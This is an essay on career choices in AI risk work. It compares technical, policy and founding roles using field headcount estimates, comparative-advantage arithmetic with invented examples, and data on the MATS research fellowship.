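# Technical, political and entrepreneurial careers in AI risk work: who should do what

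## Three kinds of work on AI risk and how many people do each

Several companies are trying to build AI systems that equal or surpass people at most intellectual work, and many researchers, including some inside those companies, think such systems could do enormous harm. A system might pursue aims its developers never intended, which researchers call misalignment. Someone might build a biological weapon with a system that works exactly as designed. Thieves might steal a system, or a small group might use one to seize power that nobody could later take back. AI risk work is paid or full-time work meant to prevent harm of this severity. Most of the people who do it call their field AI safety, and they usually include the parts that involve no engineering.

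Technical work is research and engineering meant to make AI systems safe or to measure how dangerous they are. Political work aims to change the rules for AI through policy research, government service, advocacy, campaigning and elected office. Entrepreneurial work is founding and growing companies or nonprofits that aim to reduce AI risk. Each kind is based on a different assumption about what efforts to reduce AI risk are missing, and the skills it rewards follow fairly directly from that assumption.

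### What has to be true for each kind to help

An interpretability researcher studies what happens inside a neural network. An evaluation engineer builds tests of what a model can do, such as whether it can break into other computers. A security engineer protects a company's models from theft. Technical jobs like these help only if research can solve a safety problem before dangerous systems arrive and the companies that build AI then use the solution. The work rewards people who can write code, design experiments that could prove them wrong, and drop ideas that fail. Richard Ngo (2023), in *AGI safety career advice*, told newcomers that first-year university mathematics was enough to start deep learning research and that coding skill mattered much more. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of what people can.) He also warned that most research fails and that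 a few people or projects account for most of the total output.

Political work needs a government with the legal power to set rules for AI, officials who understand the subject, politicians willing to put effort into it, and people who know what to ask for. Typical jobs are an analyst at a think tank who drafts testing requirements, an official who enforces them, and a campaigner who tries to get sympathetic candidates elected. The analyst needs deep knowledge of one subject. Ngo listed about two dozen topics, such as how to track advanced chips around the world, for which he wanted a world expert but knew of none. He thought a beginner could advance one of them within six months. Officials and campaigners depend more on persuasion, patience and a sense of how institutions make decisions. Campaign work has grown considerably since Ngo made that list. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading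 the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that by mid-October 2026, political action committees that favour AI safety had become a major source of money in the US midterm elections. Their best-known opponent, which had started with more than $100 million, took in no new donations in the last quarter.

Entrepreneurial work makes sense when useful work goes undone because no organisation exists to do it. Examples include founding a testing nonprofit, building its hiring process as an early employee, and directing a new training programme. People in these roles have to notice the gap, raise money, recruit people and make decisions with little guidance. The gap must also be one that others would not soon fill. If another group would have started the same work a few months later, the founder's counterfactual impact (the difference between what happened and what would have happened without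 them) is only those few months of work.

Many jobs combine more than one kind of work. A technical adviser in a ministry needs both engineering knowledge and tact. In *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*, the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours tells readers to learn about technical safety research and information security too, because both may matter to governing AI. Ngo described a job he called lab governance, which is getting an AI company to change its own practices. He thought companies would often accept a safety proposal that was not too burdensome, provided that someone brought them specific steps and a person ready to lead the effort. That takes technical knowledge and the political skill to change a large organisation. People also switch between kinds of work mid-career, and there are now programmes to help them. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin,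 2026) lists the Longitude DC Intensive, a course for technical people who are moving into policy. The course came out of a residency that helps people start new projects, so it is also an example of entrepreneurial work.

### How career guides described the options in 2023

The three-way division is simpler than the lists people chose from a few years ago. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published one of the best known, *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, on Cold Takes in 2023. Of its eight categories, two were technical (safety research and engineering, and information security) and two were political (jobs in government or at think tanks that advise it, and jobs in politics itself). The others were general roles at AI companies, forecasting, "meta" careers that help other people into useful jobs, and what Karnofsky called low-guidance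 options.

That last row, the entrepreneurial one, listed projects that barely existed or did not exist yet, such as writing safety standards for AI companies, auditing whether the companies meet them, arranging for outside researchers to study the most advanced models, and teaching prospective board members about AI risk. Karnofsky thought any one of these could matter hugely if it succeeded, but he put them last because he expected most readers to fit better in a job where somebody could mentor them. In the same table, he listed political jobs as suited to generalists and warned that government work would probably take a long time to have an effect.

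Ngo's guide focused on alignment research (work on getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend) and governance. It gave long reading lists for alignment but only a paragraph on government jobs, which he said were outside his expertise. It treated founding something new more as an attitude than as a career. He wrote that most good things in the field were not happening, because nobody had got around to them, and described a friend who had held four jobs at four leading research organisations, each created after she proposed it. He encouraged this kind of initiative except in outreach and political advocacy, where he wanted people to hold back because he feared that overconfident advocates with little technical knowledge would come to dominate the discussion.

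Ngo advised people to choose work by personal fit, meaning what they are very good at and enjoy. He thought the gap between a great fit and a mediocre one outweighed most differences in importance between jobs. Karnofsky likewise advised against rushing into a mediocre fit and preferred that people build skills outside the field while they waited for a good one. Both wrote their guides for individual readers and did not try to say how many people the field should have in each kind of work.

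### Field-building

The careers Karnofsky calls "meta" are now called field-building, which means recruiting, training, funding and connecting people who work on AI risk. Field-building spans the three kinds of work, since a field-builder may train engineers one month and policy analysts the next. Starting a field-building organisation is entrepreneurial work, and running an established one is mostly management.

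The argument for fieldbuilding is that a few people can bring many others into the field. 80,000 Hours' 2026 guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* gives the example of BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety with a staff of seven. More than 7,000 people have taken part, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time jobs in the field. Most of those people might have entered it anyway, but if the courses made each of them only 10 percentage points more likely to do so, BlueDot has added the equivalent of nearly 100 careers, far more than seven people could supply by doing the work themselves.

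This result depends on the 10% figure, which 80,000 Hours assumed for the example. At 1%, the courses would have produced ten careers, still more than the seven staff, but by a margin small enough for bad luck to erase. Survey evidence suggests that field-building matters. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's largest funder, asked several hundred people in the field what had shaped their path, and over 60% named a specific field-building project among the most important factors. But the survey reached only people who had entered the field, and some who sincerely credited a course might have made the same decision six months later because of a book or a friend.

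### McAleese's count

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (Stephen McAleese, 2025) is the most complete estimate of how many people do this work. Published in September 2025, it updates his 2022 count. McAleese listed every AI safety organisation he could find, noted when each began, and estimated its staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one full-time worker or the equivalent in part-time workers. To estimate staff numbers, he looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output, then made what he described as an intuitive guess.

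| | FTEs in 2022 | FTEs in 2025 | Organisations in 2025 | Yearly growth in FTEs, from fitted curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | about 300 | 604 | 67 | 21% |
| Non-technical | about 100 | 500 | 49 | about 30% |
| Total | about 400 | about 1,100 | 116 | |

The number of technical organisations grew by 24% a year and the number of non-technical ones by about 30%. More than half of the technical groups in McAleese's table have five FTEs or fewer, and about 30 of the roughly 70 started in 2023 or later. The largest technical entry is the UK government's AI Security Institute and the largest non-technical one is the European AI Office, each with 50 FTEs. The Centre for the Governance of AI is the second-largest non-technical entry, with 40.

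The growth rates call for more caution than the totals. McAleese had no staff figures for past years, so he gave each organisation its 2025 size from the day it was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, when the company was new, because it has 30 in the 2025 list. A commenter who had been around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people in the whole field that year, against the 50 or so that the method produces, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. Overcounting the early years makes growth look slower, so real growth since 2010 was probably faster than 21% or 30%. The 30% can also only be some sort of average, because it comes from a straight line, which adds the same number of people every year and so grows by a smaller percentage as the total rises.

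Comparing the two totals directly, by contrast, overstates growth, because the 2025 list includes organisations that existed in 2022 but were missed in the earlier count. On that comparison, technical FTEs rose from 300 to 600 in three years, or 26% a year, and non-technical FTEs rose from 100 to 500, or 71% a year.

Most of the criticism in the comments was about what the list still misses. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI pointed out that McAleese had given it 10 technical FTEs when the true figure was about 18, that Chinese institutes were largely absent, and that many academics work on safety outside organisations that use the name. The researcher suggested calling the result a count of people at AI safety organisations, and McAleese agreed. Another reader noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years and reasoned that the current figure might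 also be 50 to 100% too low, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. That inference is a bit too strong, because part of the increase came from McAleese's new assumption about past staff sizes rather than from missing groups. Some commenters thought the list also overcounts. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which has 25 non-technical FTEs in the table, thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the risks of very advanced AI. The undercount looks larger than the overcount, probably by a lot.

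McAleese's two categories also fit badly with the three kinds of work. "Non-technical" covers think tanks, regulators, protest groups, forecasters and a grantmaker. Groups labelled as advocacy in his table have 79 of its 489 non-technical FTEs, about one in six. A separate count, also from 2025, gives a more detailed breakdown of policy researchers and advocates in the United States. Entrepreneurial work has no category. The training programme MATS and the shared workspaces Constellation and LISA are field-building organisations, but their 48 FTEs are counted under technical research. Some organisations appear in both categories. The AI Security Institute has 50 technical FTEs and 25 non-technical ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is listed as a technical organisation until 2024 and as an advocacy group from that year, with half the staff.

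### What newer figures add

McAleese's count appears to be the latest public one of the whole field. 80,000 Hours still relied on it in 2026 when it said that more than a thousand people work full time on the problem. Its co-founder Benjamin Todd has said that it commissioned newer estimates from a professional-grade forecaster and had not published them. From knowing the organisations, he thought that thousands of people work on misalignment, and he was pretty confident that the number did not reach tens of thousands. McAleese's list would contain about 1,400 people by September 2026 if his growth rates held for another year.

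Partial figures from 2026 suggest that the true number is higher. BlueDot, for example, says that nearly 1,000 of its former participants have full-time jobs in AI safety. That is almost as many people as McAleese counted in total, and it is hard to believe that one course provider taught nearly everybody in the field. Either the field has grown very fast or, more likely, BlueDot counts many jobs that McAleese does not.

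Estimates for the AI companies also differ. Olson (2026), in the March Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated how many of the companies' staff work on safety. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, gives the figure as about 373 of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. McAleese counted 85 technical FTEs at the first three and had no entry for xAI. For OpenAI alone, McAleese had 15 and Olson about 200. OpenAI is very unlikely to have hired 185 safety researchers in six months. McAleese judged the size of a team by its published safety research, whereas Olson seems to have counted a broader range of safety roles, though Mentat complains that the column doesn't define the term. Replacing McAleese's figure for the companies with Olson's raises the technical total by nearly 300, or about 50%.

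The field probably has between 1,500 and a few thousand people, most of them technical workers if all the safety staff at AI companies are counted. The imbalance is greater among newcomers. According to 80,000 Hours, the field-building organisations Kairos and Constellation estimated that programmes would train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026 and only around 300 fellows for everything else. Some research fellows study policy, so these figures don't exactly separate technical from political work. But few of the 2,000 will have trained to run a campaign or an organisation.

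### Why a headcount cannot show where people are short

Which kind of work the next person should do depends on marginal value, which is what one more worker adds to a kind of work given those already doing it. The table's headcounts, 600 on one side and 500 on the other, give only the number of people already there, so they don't show that the next person should join the smaller side.

A small calculation shows how little that settles. Suppose that the value of each kind of work grows with the logarithm of the number of people doing it, a common way to model diminishing returns (the fall in marginal value as more people do the same kind of work). If $n$ people do the work and $a$ stands for how much it matters, then

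$$V = a \ln n, \qquad \frac{dV}{dn} = \frac{a}{n}.$$

If $a$ is equal for both sides, one more non-technical worker adds 1/500 and one more technical worker adds 1/600, so the non-technical worker adds 20% more. If technical work matters 1.3 times as much, the technical worker adds more. Nobody knows $a$ even to within a factor of three, and the undercounting in the data is larger than the gap between 500 and 600. The logarithm is also an assumption. A campaign may achieve nothing until it is large enough to win a vote, in which case each recruit up to that point adds more than the last.

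There is also no natural target for the total. In the discussion under his post, McAleese gave two extremes, Newton, who found the law of gravitation alone, and the Apollo programme, which took about 400,000 people. For cases closer to AI safety, he cited the Human Genome Project, with around 3,000 researchers, and the Pfizer vaccine, with around 2,000 (he got these numbers from ChatGPT). He concluded that a few thousand talented people can solve a major technical problem. Another commenter replied that having too few people would be a much worse mistake than having too many. Both could be right, and neither view implies anything about how to divide the people.

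Vacancies are better evidence of a shortage than total headcounts. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, had 35 staff in August 2026, four more than in McAleese's table the year before. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wants to make it many times larger. She told Business Insider that METR could raise the money but was held back by a lack of capable people, even with salaries of up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview. So there is a shortage even on the side of the table with more people. 80,000 Hours reports that IAPS, a think tank that runs a three-month policy fellowship, had thousands of applications for one round but at the same time heard from only a few qualified candidates for a job helping to run it. McAleese's count would put fellows and organisers in the same column,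 so it would not show this difference.

People also disagree about what holds the field back. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay from 2026, argues that extra effort does more good in advocacy than in research. It notes that industry had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission in 2023 as civil society did, and cites a February 2026 survey in which leaders of the field ranked advocacy, policy and governance as their top priorities. The meeting ratio shows that advocates are outnumbered, but not whether one more would get a meeting or change anyone's mind. In 2023, Ngo thought that concrete proposals for what governments should do were scarce and that people overrated analysis. If he was right, more campaigners in Brussels would mostly have asked officials to act without specifying how. Counting the people in each kind of work wouldn't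 show which view is right. Ngo could have been right about 2023 and the newer essay about 2026, because a lot has changed since, including how much attention governments pay to AI.

FTEs are also a poor unit when a few researchers produce most of the useful results. A kind of work with 600 people can still be short of five such researchers, and another hundred average recruits would add little. Even a perfect measure of an average recruit's marginal value would ignore differences between recruits. An engineer who writes well and a lawyer who cannot code face the same shortages but should probably respond differently, because each would give up something different by taking the job.

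## The comparative advantage argument, with a worked example

Economists use the idea of comparative advantage to compare what different workers give up. David Ricardo worked it out for trade between countries in the chapter *On Foreign Trade* of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). He supposed that a batch of cloth takes 100 men a year to make in England and 90 in Portugal, and that a batch of wine takes 120 men in England and 80 in Portugal. Portugal needs fewer men for both goods, so it has an absolute advantage in both. Ricardo argued that it should still make wine and buy its cloth from England. If each country makes one batch of each good, their 390 workers produce two batches of cloth and two of wine. If the 220 English workers make only cloth and the 170 Portuguese workers make only wine, they produce 2.2 batches of cloth and slightly more than 2.1 of wine.

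This is because the workers who make a batch of wine could instead make 1.2 batches of cloth in England, but only about 0.9 in Portugal. In a footnote, Ricardo applied the same reasoning to two men who can both make shoes and hats. One is a fifth better at hats and a third better at shoes, so he should make the shoes and leave the hats to the other.

In 1951 the economist A. D. Roy extended the idea from countries to individual workers. In his model, workers choose between hunting and fishing. As Autor (2026) explains in *Comparative Advantage, Self-Selection, and the Roy Model*, a set of MIT lecture slides, a worker hunts if their hunting skill divided by their fishing skill is greater than the pay for fishing divided by the pay for hunting. The best hunter will therefore fish if fishing pays them more. Suppose that people who are good at policy also tend to be good at research, and that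 research skill varies much more. If pay followed skill, research would attract most of the people who are good at both, and those left in policy would be worse than average at policy. The quality of the people already in a job is therefore poor evidence of who should be doing it.

In Roy's model, workers need to know only what each job would pay them, because pay reflects what is scarce. Salaries in AI risk work reflect the value of the work much less well, and many jobs are single posts that need one full-time person, so the assignment problem is a closer model. It matches people to posts, with at most one person per post and one post per person, to maximize total value. Koopmans and Beckmann (1955) applied it to the location of industry in *Assignment Problems and the Location of Economic Activities*.

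### Two people and two posts

Take one technical post, one political post and two people, $i$ and $j$. Let $v(i,\text{tech})$ be the value that $i$ would produce in the technical post, and so on. The group does better with $i$ in the technical post when

$$v(i,\text{tech}) + v(j,\text{pol}) > v(i,\text{pol}) + v(j,\text{tech}),$$

which is the same as

$$v(i,\text{tech}) - v(i,\text{pol}) > v(j,\text{tech}) - v(j,\text{pol}).$$

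The person with the larger difference takes the technical post. The other has a comparative advantage in political work, because the group gives up less technical work by putting that person in the political post.

This rule uses differences where Ricardo used ratios, and the two methods can give different answers. Suppose $i$ would produce 10 in the technical post and 6 in the political one, and $j$ would produce 3 and 1. The differences are 4 and 2, so $i$ takes the technical post and the total is 11. Swapping them would give a total of 9. But $j$ is three times as good at technical work as at political work, while $i$ is only 1.67 times as good, so Ricardo's method would assign the technical post to $j$.

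Ricardo's answer is right if people can divide their time. Suppose the numbers are a year's output and the group needs exactly 1 unit of political work. If $j$ spends the year producing it, the group also gets 10 units of technical work from $i$. If $i$ produces it instead, that takes a sixth of a year, and the group gets 11.33 units of technical work, 8.33 from $i$ and 3 from $j$. But a post advising a member of Congress takes one person for the whole year. The group then has only two options: $j$ takes the post and $i$ does technical work, for a total of 11, or they swap, for a total of 9. Economists model these situations separately, and Dupuy (2008), in *The Assignment of Workers to Tasks, Wage Distribution, and Technical Change*, shows that the same abilities and tasks lead to different wages in each.

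The ratios also determine who should take which post when the two kinds of work multiply each other's value, even if nobody can divide their time. Economists call this complementarity. A law that requires safety tests achieves little without good tests, and companies can ignore good tests that no law requires. If the total is technical output times political output, putting $i$ in the technical post and $j$ in the political post gives 10 × 1 = 10, while swapping them gives 3 × 6 = 18. Proposals for a fixed ratio of advocates to policy researchers depend on something like complementarity.

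The best-known career advice on the subject runs into this problem. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* (2018), written mainly by Benjamin Todd, gives an example in which Carlie would produce 2 units of impact in research and 7 in outreach, and Dave would produce 1 and 4. With one post of each kind, Dave should do research because 7 + 1 is more than 2 + 4, even though he is worse at it than Carlie and better at outreach. The article's appendix repeats the example with research and outreach multiplied together and reaches the same answer, but only because it changes Dave's outreach score from 4 to 3, probably by mistake. With the original 4, the product is 7 if Dave does research and 8 if Carlie does, so they should swap jobs.

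### Ana, Ben and Cho

An example with three people is closer to the choice in AI risk work. The numbers are invented and all on one scale.

| | Research | Policy | Founding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Ben | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Cho | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Research is the best job for each of them, and Ana has an absolute advantage in all three jobs. There is one post of each kind, so there are six ways to fill the posts.

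| Research | Policy | Founding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben | Cho | 18 |
| Ana | Cho | Ben | 17 |
| Ben | Ana | Cho | **21** |
| Cho | Ana | Ben | 16 |
| Ben | Cho | Ana | 19 |
| Cho | Ben | Ana | 15 |

The total is highest when Ana works in policy, although she is the best researcher and research is her best job. Ben is nearly as good a researcher but much worse at everything else. Ana is 2 worse at policy than at research, while Ben is 5 worse, so Ben does research. Cho is equally good at policy and founding, and takes founding because Ana is 2 better at policy than at founding.

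Ana can reach the same answer by asking what her decision changes. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* (2018) defines this as the value of the job, minus what would have happened in that job anyway, plus what the person she displaces does instead. Without Ana, Ben would do research and Cho would take one of the other posts, for a total of 13. If Ana takes the research post, she produces 10, the group loses Ben's 9, and Ben produces 4 in policy, so she adds 5, even though research is where she would produce the most. She would add more in the other posts, 8 in policy or 6 by founding something, because one of them would otherwise be empty.

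People who worry about being replaceable often leave out the last step of the formula. They would subtract Ben's 9 from Ana's 10 and conclude that her research was worth only 1. That would be about right if Ben would otherwise take a job that does nothing about AI risk, but not if he would take the policy post.

This assumes that the others respond. If Ben is set on policy whatever Ana does, she should take the research post, and the total is 18. How much people respond depends on whether they hear what the field needs, act on it, and agree about what matters.

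### Diminishing returns

The case for putting Ana in policy depends on either a limited number of posts or diminishing returns. Without either, all three could do research at full value, for a total of 24, more than any division of the work could produce.

Suppose instead that anyone may do research, but the second researcher counts for half and the third for a quarter. If all three do research, they produce 10 + 4.5 + 1.25 = 15.75, well below 21. The result changes if returns fall more slowly. Let the second researcher count for a fraction $d$ of full value and the third for $d^2$. Until $d$ reaches about 0.78, each person should do a different kind of work. Above that, Ana and Ben should do research while Cho founds something, and above about 0.89 all three should do research.

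In a large field, $d$ is very close to 1. If the value of research grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers, the 601st researcher adds 99.8% as much as the 600th. A commenter on *Comparative advantage in the talent market*, a 2018 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the hundredth person in operations is about as useful as the ninety-ninth, so people who share the same goals should take the job in which they would do the most good at the margin. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many people in AI risk work came from it.) 80,000 Hours also suggested that comparative advantage might matter less in large populations than in small teams.

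The objection seems right about entry-level research jobs, which are numerous and fairly similar. It's much weaker for a policy lead or a director, because many of the organisations McAleese counted are tiny and have no use for a second director. People can also still complement each other in a large population. In another example from 80,000 Hours, 30 people like Carlie and 30 like Dave can either do the work directly or earn money to fund it. Each direct worker costs 2 dollars. A Carlie produces 3 units of value in direct work or earns 4 dollars, and a Dave produces 1 unit or earns 2 dollars. If all the Daves earn money, they can fund all the Carlies, who produce 90 units. If 20 Carlies earn money instead, they can fund everyone else, but those 40 people produce only 60 units. So the Daves should earn the money even though each Carlie could earn twice as much, and the same would hold with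 30,000 of each.

### The advice 80,000 Hours gives

80,000 Hours was making a version of this argument by 2016. Its piece *The value of coordination* compared doing good in a community of thousands to a multiplayer game, because each person's choice changes what the others do. In 2018, 80,000 Hours recommended what it called the portfolio approach. A person lists the best opportunities open to the whole community, works out the ideal division of people among them, and then looks for the move that brings the community closer to that division.

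Nobody can do this in full for thousands of people, and 80,000 Hours doesn't expect them to. Its advice is to start with the job in which a person would do the most good if nobody else responded, then adjust if there is good evidence about other people. 80,000 Hours also offers a formula, with a warning that it is very rough:

Long-term impact = (career capital + role impact) × (personal fit + relative fit)

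Career capital is the skills, connections and credentials that a job provides. Personal fit is how good someone would be at a job compared with the people who usually do it, and relative fit is how good they would be compared with others in the same community. For example, someone who is very analytical by ordinary standards may be only average among people in AI safety. They could have high personal fit for research but low relative fit.

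The article's clearest real example involves only two people. In 80,000 Hours' early days, Todd and someone called Matt each considered either running the organization or earning money to fund it. They judged that Todd would run it better and Matt would earn more, so Todd became chief executive and Matt earned to give. They knew each other and were choosing between the same two jobs, whereas few people deciding between a research fellowship and a job in Congress know that much about their competitors.

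People also use the term to mean nearly the opposite. West (2022), in *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, described job candidates at the Centre for Effective Altruism who thought they should stay in their current jobs because they were the best in the world at optimising an obscure database there. West replied that an organisation may need a mediocre graphic designer more than the world needs a superb database optimiser. Kuhn, in *Some stories about comparative advantage*, is glad that he ignored his comparative advantage and ran an effective altruism student group, although he was not the best fit for it. In the sense used here, he may well have followed his comparative advantage. His weakness as an organiser counts against the choice only if a better organiser was available or he had something more valuable to do.

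### Whether the values are comparable

The table puts research, policy and founding on one scale, which nobody has in practice. A researcher might find a new way to detect deception in a model, while a campaigner might change two votes in a committee. Comparing these results requires an estimate of how much each one lowers the chance of a disaster. 80,000 Hours suggests asking an employer what yearly donation it would value as much as a particular hire. The answer is in dollars, but each organisation is likely to overrate its own work, so answers from a laboratory and a think tank may not be comparable either.

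The size of the gaps between the numbers matters as much as their order. If research output is heavy-tailed (a few people account for most of it), the best researcher may be worth several times as much as the second best. Ana's value in research is 10 in the example, but if it were above 13, she should do research. It would be easy to misjudge a very good researcher by that much.

### Training and motivation

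Skills also change, partly because of the jobs people take. In the comments on *Comparative advantage in the talent market*, one commenter imagined that C is 50% better than D at operations and 75% better at research. Operations staff are scarce, so C takes an operations job and D becomes a researcher. Later E, who is better than C at operations, arrives, but by then C would find it hard to move back into research. Another commenter recalled that the supposed shortage had been of web developers, then of AI strategy researchers, then of operations staff. A shortage may well end before someone finishes training to fill it.

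Practice can also create an advantage that wasn't there at the start. One of Autor's examples is heart attack treatment in the United States, where hospitals that operate more often become better at operating. Patients suited to surgery gain a lot at these hospitals, but those least suited to it might do better at one that specialises in drug treatment. Something similar could happen in AI risk work. A field that has trained researchers for ten years will have good mentors for researchers and few for campaigners, so a newcomer's best job partly reflects what the field did earlier. The better mentoring is a good reason for the newcomer to do research, but not for the field to keep recruiting the same sort of people.

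Motivation changes the numbers too. If Ana dislikes policy work and produces 6 there instead of 8, the best total falls to 19, and she would do just as well founding something. One commenter on the 2018 post worked on biological risks because of comparative advantage, despite thinking AI was the bigger problem. They had struggled with motivation in an earlier public health job that seemed worthwhile. So it makes sense to estimate what someone will produce after two years in a job they would not have chosen, rather than what they could produce on a good day.

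### What people can learn from job offers

Ana can do the calculation only if she knows about Ben and Cho. In a field of more than a thousand people, she won't know who else is applying, let alone what they would do if she took the job. West thought that only the hiring manager is likely to know the pool of candidates, and that the theory misleads people more often than it helps them. In practice, Ana should apply and let employers compare the candidates.

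Candidates can learn something about the pool from offers and rejections, but the strongest candidates learn the least. If all three people apply for all three posts, Ana is every employer's first choice, and she can't tell from three offers which one to accept. If she takes the research post because it's her best job, Ben and Cho are rejected there and fill the other two, for a total of 18 at most. The group loses at least 3 this way, even though everyone has a job and every employer has hired the best candidate still available.

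Ana needs to know how far ahead of the next candidate she is in each field. She leads by 1 in research, 4 in policy and 2 in founding, which suggests she should choose policy. 80,000 Hours recommends asking hiring managers how large the lead is and what the other candidates would do if they didn't get the job. Managers can probably give a rough answer to the first question, but they have less reason to know the answer to the second. A manager who wants to hire Ana also has a motive to overstate her lead.

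A market would solve the problem with prices. Suppose the price was 4 for the research post, 1 for the policy post and 0 for founding. After subtracting these prices, Ana would value research, policy and founding at 6, 7 and 6, so she would choose policy. Ben would value them at 5, 3 and 3 and choose research, and Cho would value them at 1, 3 and 4 and choose founding. None of them would need to know about the others, because the prices would account for how much other people could do with each post. AI risk work has no such prices. Surveys of what employers need are a crude substitute, and vacancies that stay open for months are a somewhat better one.

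### Disagreement about AI risk

People who agree about Ana's abilities may still disagree about where she should work, because the values in the table depend on what they think will happen with AI. Someone who expects dangerous systems within a few years, before research can make them safe, will give policy higher numbers. Someone who thinks governments will act too slowly, or that laws won't help until researchers know what to require, will give research higher numbers.

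How much more research must be worth before Ana should do it depends on how many research posts there are. If there is exactly one post of each kind, research would have to be worth more than four times as much as in the table, because a higher value for research also makes Ben more valuable there. But if anyone may do research and the second researcher counts for half, multiplying the research column by 1.5 is enough. Ana and Ben in research and Cho as a founder then produce 25.75, slightly more than the 25.5 they would produce if Ana worked in policy. If there is one post of each kind and policy is worth less than half as much as in the table, Ana should be the founder and Cho should work in policy.

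People in the field disagree about the relative importance of research and policy by much more than a factor of 1.5. Some of the values may even be negative. Ngo feared in 2023 that overconfident advocates could do harm. If that is true of a particular candidate, it's better to leave the post empty.

80,000 Hours proposes a compromise for people who value the options differently from the rest of their community. In its example, a person rates one option at 10 and another at 11, while the others rate them at 30 and 10. The person should usually take the option the others prefer, because the others may be right and the goodwill may bring favours in return. A researcher who only slightly prefers the laboratory could therefore accept a policy job that colleagues think is much more important.

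*Comparative advantage in the talent market* went further, arguing that people with a large enough comparative advantage should be willing to work on problems they don't consider the most important. Some commenters disliked this. One, who would accept only explicit trades on favourable terms, thought people would end up doing what was popular in the community rather than what was right. Another pointed out such trades are hard to undo. If one person learns operations and the other spends years becoming an expert in a subject they consider less important, the operations manager can use those skills almost anywhere, while the expert may have to start again if the deal breaks down.

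## Training technical researchers: the MATS programme

Research fellowships have become the usual way into technical work on AI risk. They pay people to spend a few months on a research project under an experienced mentor, and most fellows then look for a job in the field. MATS, originally the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, is one of the most prestigious. Its surveys of alumni and interviews with the organisations that hire them provide some evidence about how much training changes what people do and which kinds of researcher are scarce.

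### How MATS works and whom it admits

Fellows in the autumn 2026 round spent ten weeks, until 4 December, working with mentors from organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research. MATS gave each fellow a stipend of $5,000 a month and a computing budget of $8,000 a month, and paid for housing, meals and travel. In its next call for applicants, MATS raised the stipend to $6,400 a month and the computing budget for technical projects to as much as $16,000. Halfway through, fellows write a research plan explaining what danger their project addresses and how the results would reduce it. Ryan Kidd, the programme's co-executive director, told Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that these plans and the mentors' opinions largely decide who may stay for an extension.

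The pilot in the winter of 2021–22 had five participants, including Kidd, and the next round had about 30. By the winter of 2023–24, MATS had 63 fellows and 20 mentors. MATS's *Summer 2025* page lists 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and its *Summer 2026* page lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The average number of fellows per mentor fell from about three in the winter of 2023–24 to just over one in the summer of 2026. MATS has also moved to three rounds a year.

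Applications grew faster than places. Kidd, commenting under his essay *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), gave an acceptance rate of 33% for summer 2022, the first round with open applications, and 4.3% for summer 2025. The 2025 figure is a share of everyone who completed the first stage; among those who completed every stage, the rate was about 7%. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 2,210 applications for summer 2026, which implies a rate of 5.4%, but MATS changed its application process that year, so the figures may not be comparable.

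Until 2026, each mentor or group of mentors reviewed its own applicants. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's data, describes the more centralised process that replaced this. A language model screened the applications and then scored those that passed. On the largest track, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. About 600 people then applied to particular mentors, who ranked them, and MATS made about 120 offers.

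The same analysis found that a timed programming test poorly predicted who would do well. In three rounds, a randomly chosen admitted applicant had outscored a randomly chosen rejected one 70 to 78% of the time, but the scores had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. The test may still help to screen out weak applicants, since most people with low scores were never admitted and so never rated. But even the whole application explained only 8 to 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the round. A programme that rejects about 19 in 20 applicants on evidence this weak must turn away many who would have done as well as those it admits.

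Kidd told Haimes that MATS picks the people who can most quickly go on to lead research or build the field, because they can then make room for others. It therefore doesn't try to admit the people it would change the most. In its 2024 study of employers' needs, discussed below, MATS said that selecting applicants who were already "90 percent of the way there" was more reliable than training even a fast learner from scratch.

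### Where the alumni go

MATS reports that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security, and that 10% co-founded an organisation that is still active, such as Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. These are high rates for any training programme, but "working on AI safety" is a broad category. In a 2024 survey of MATS alumni, 78% said they worked on alignment, with 49% in a job or internship and 29% doing independent research, which is often much less secure.

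Results soon after the programme can also look worse. MATS followed up the fellows who had received extensions in spring 2024 and found that 61% were working full time on AI safety within five months, while 17% had no job by that December. Only 6% had joined a technical safety organisation. Most of the fellows had hoped to work at a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of one of them succeeding.

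Other fellowships seem to place people at a similar rate. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay looked at 647 alumni profiles from nine programmes, including MATS, and estimated that around 80% were still in the field. He made the estimate quickly, with no formal definition of AI safety work, and included only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. People who left the field have less reason to mention it, so the true rate is probably lower. Employers that run fellowships can also use them to assess potential hires. Anthropic says more than 35% of past participants in its fellowship joined the company full time to work on safety.

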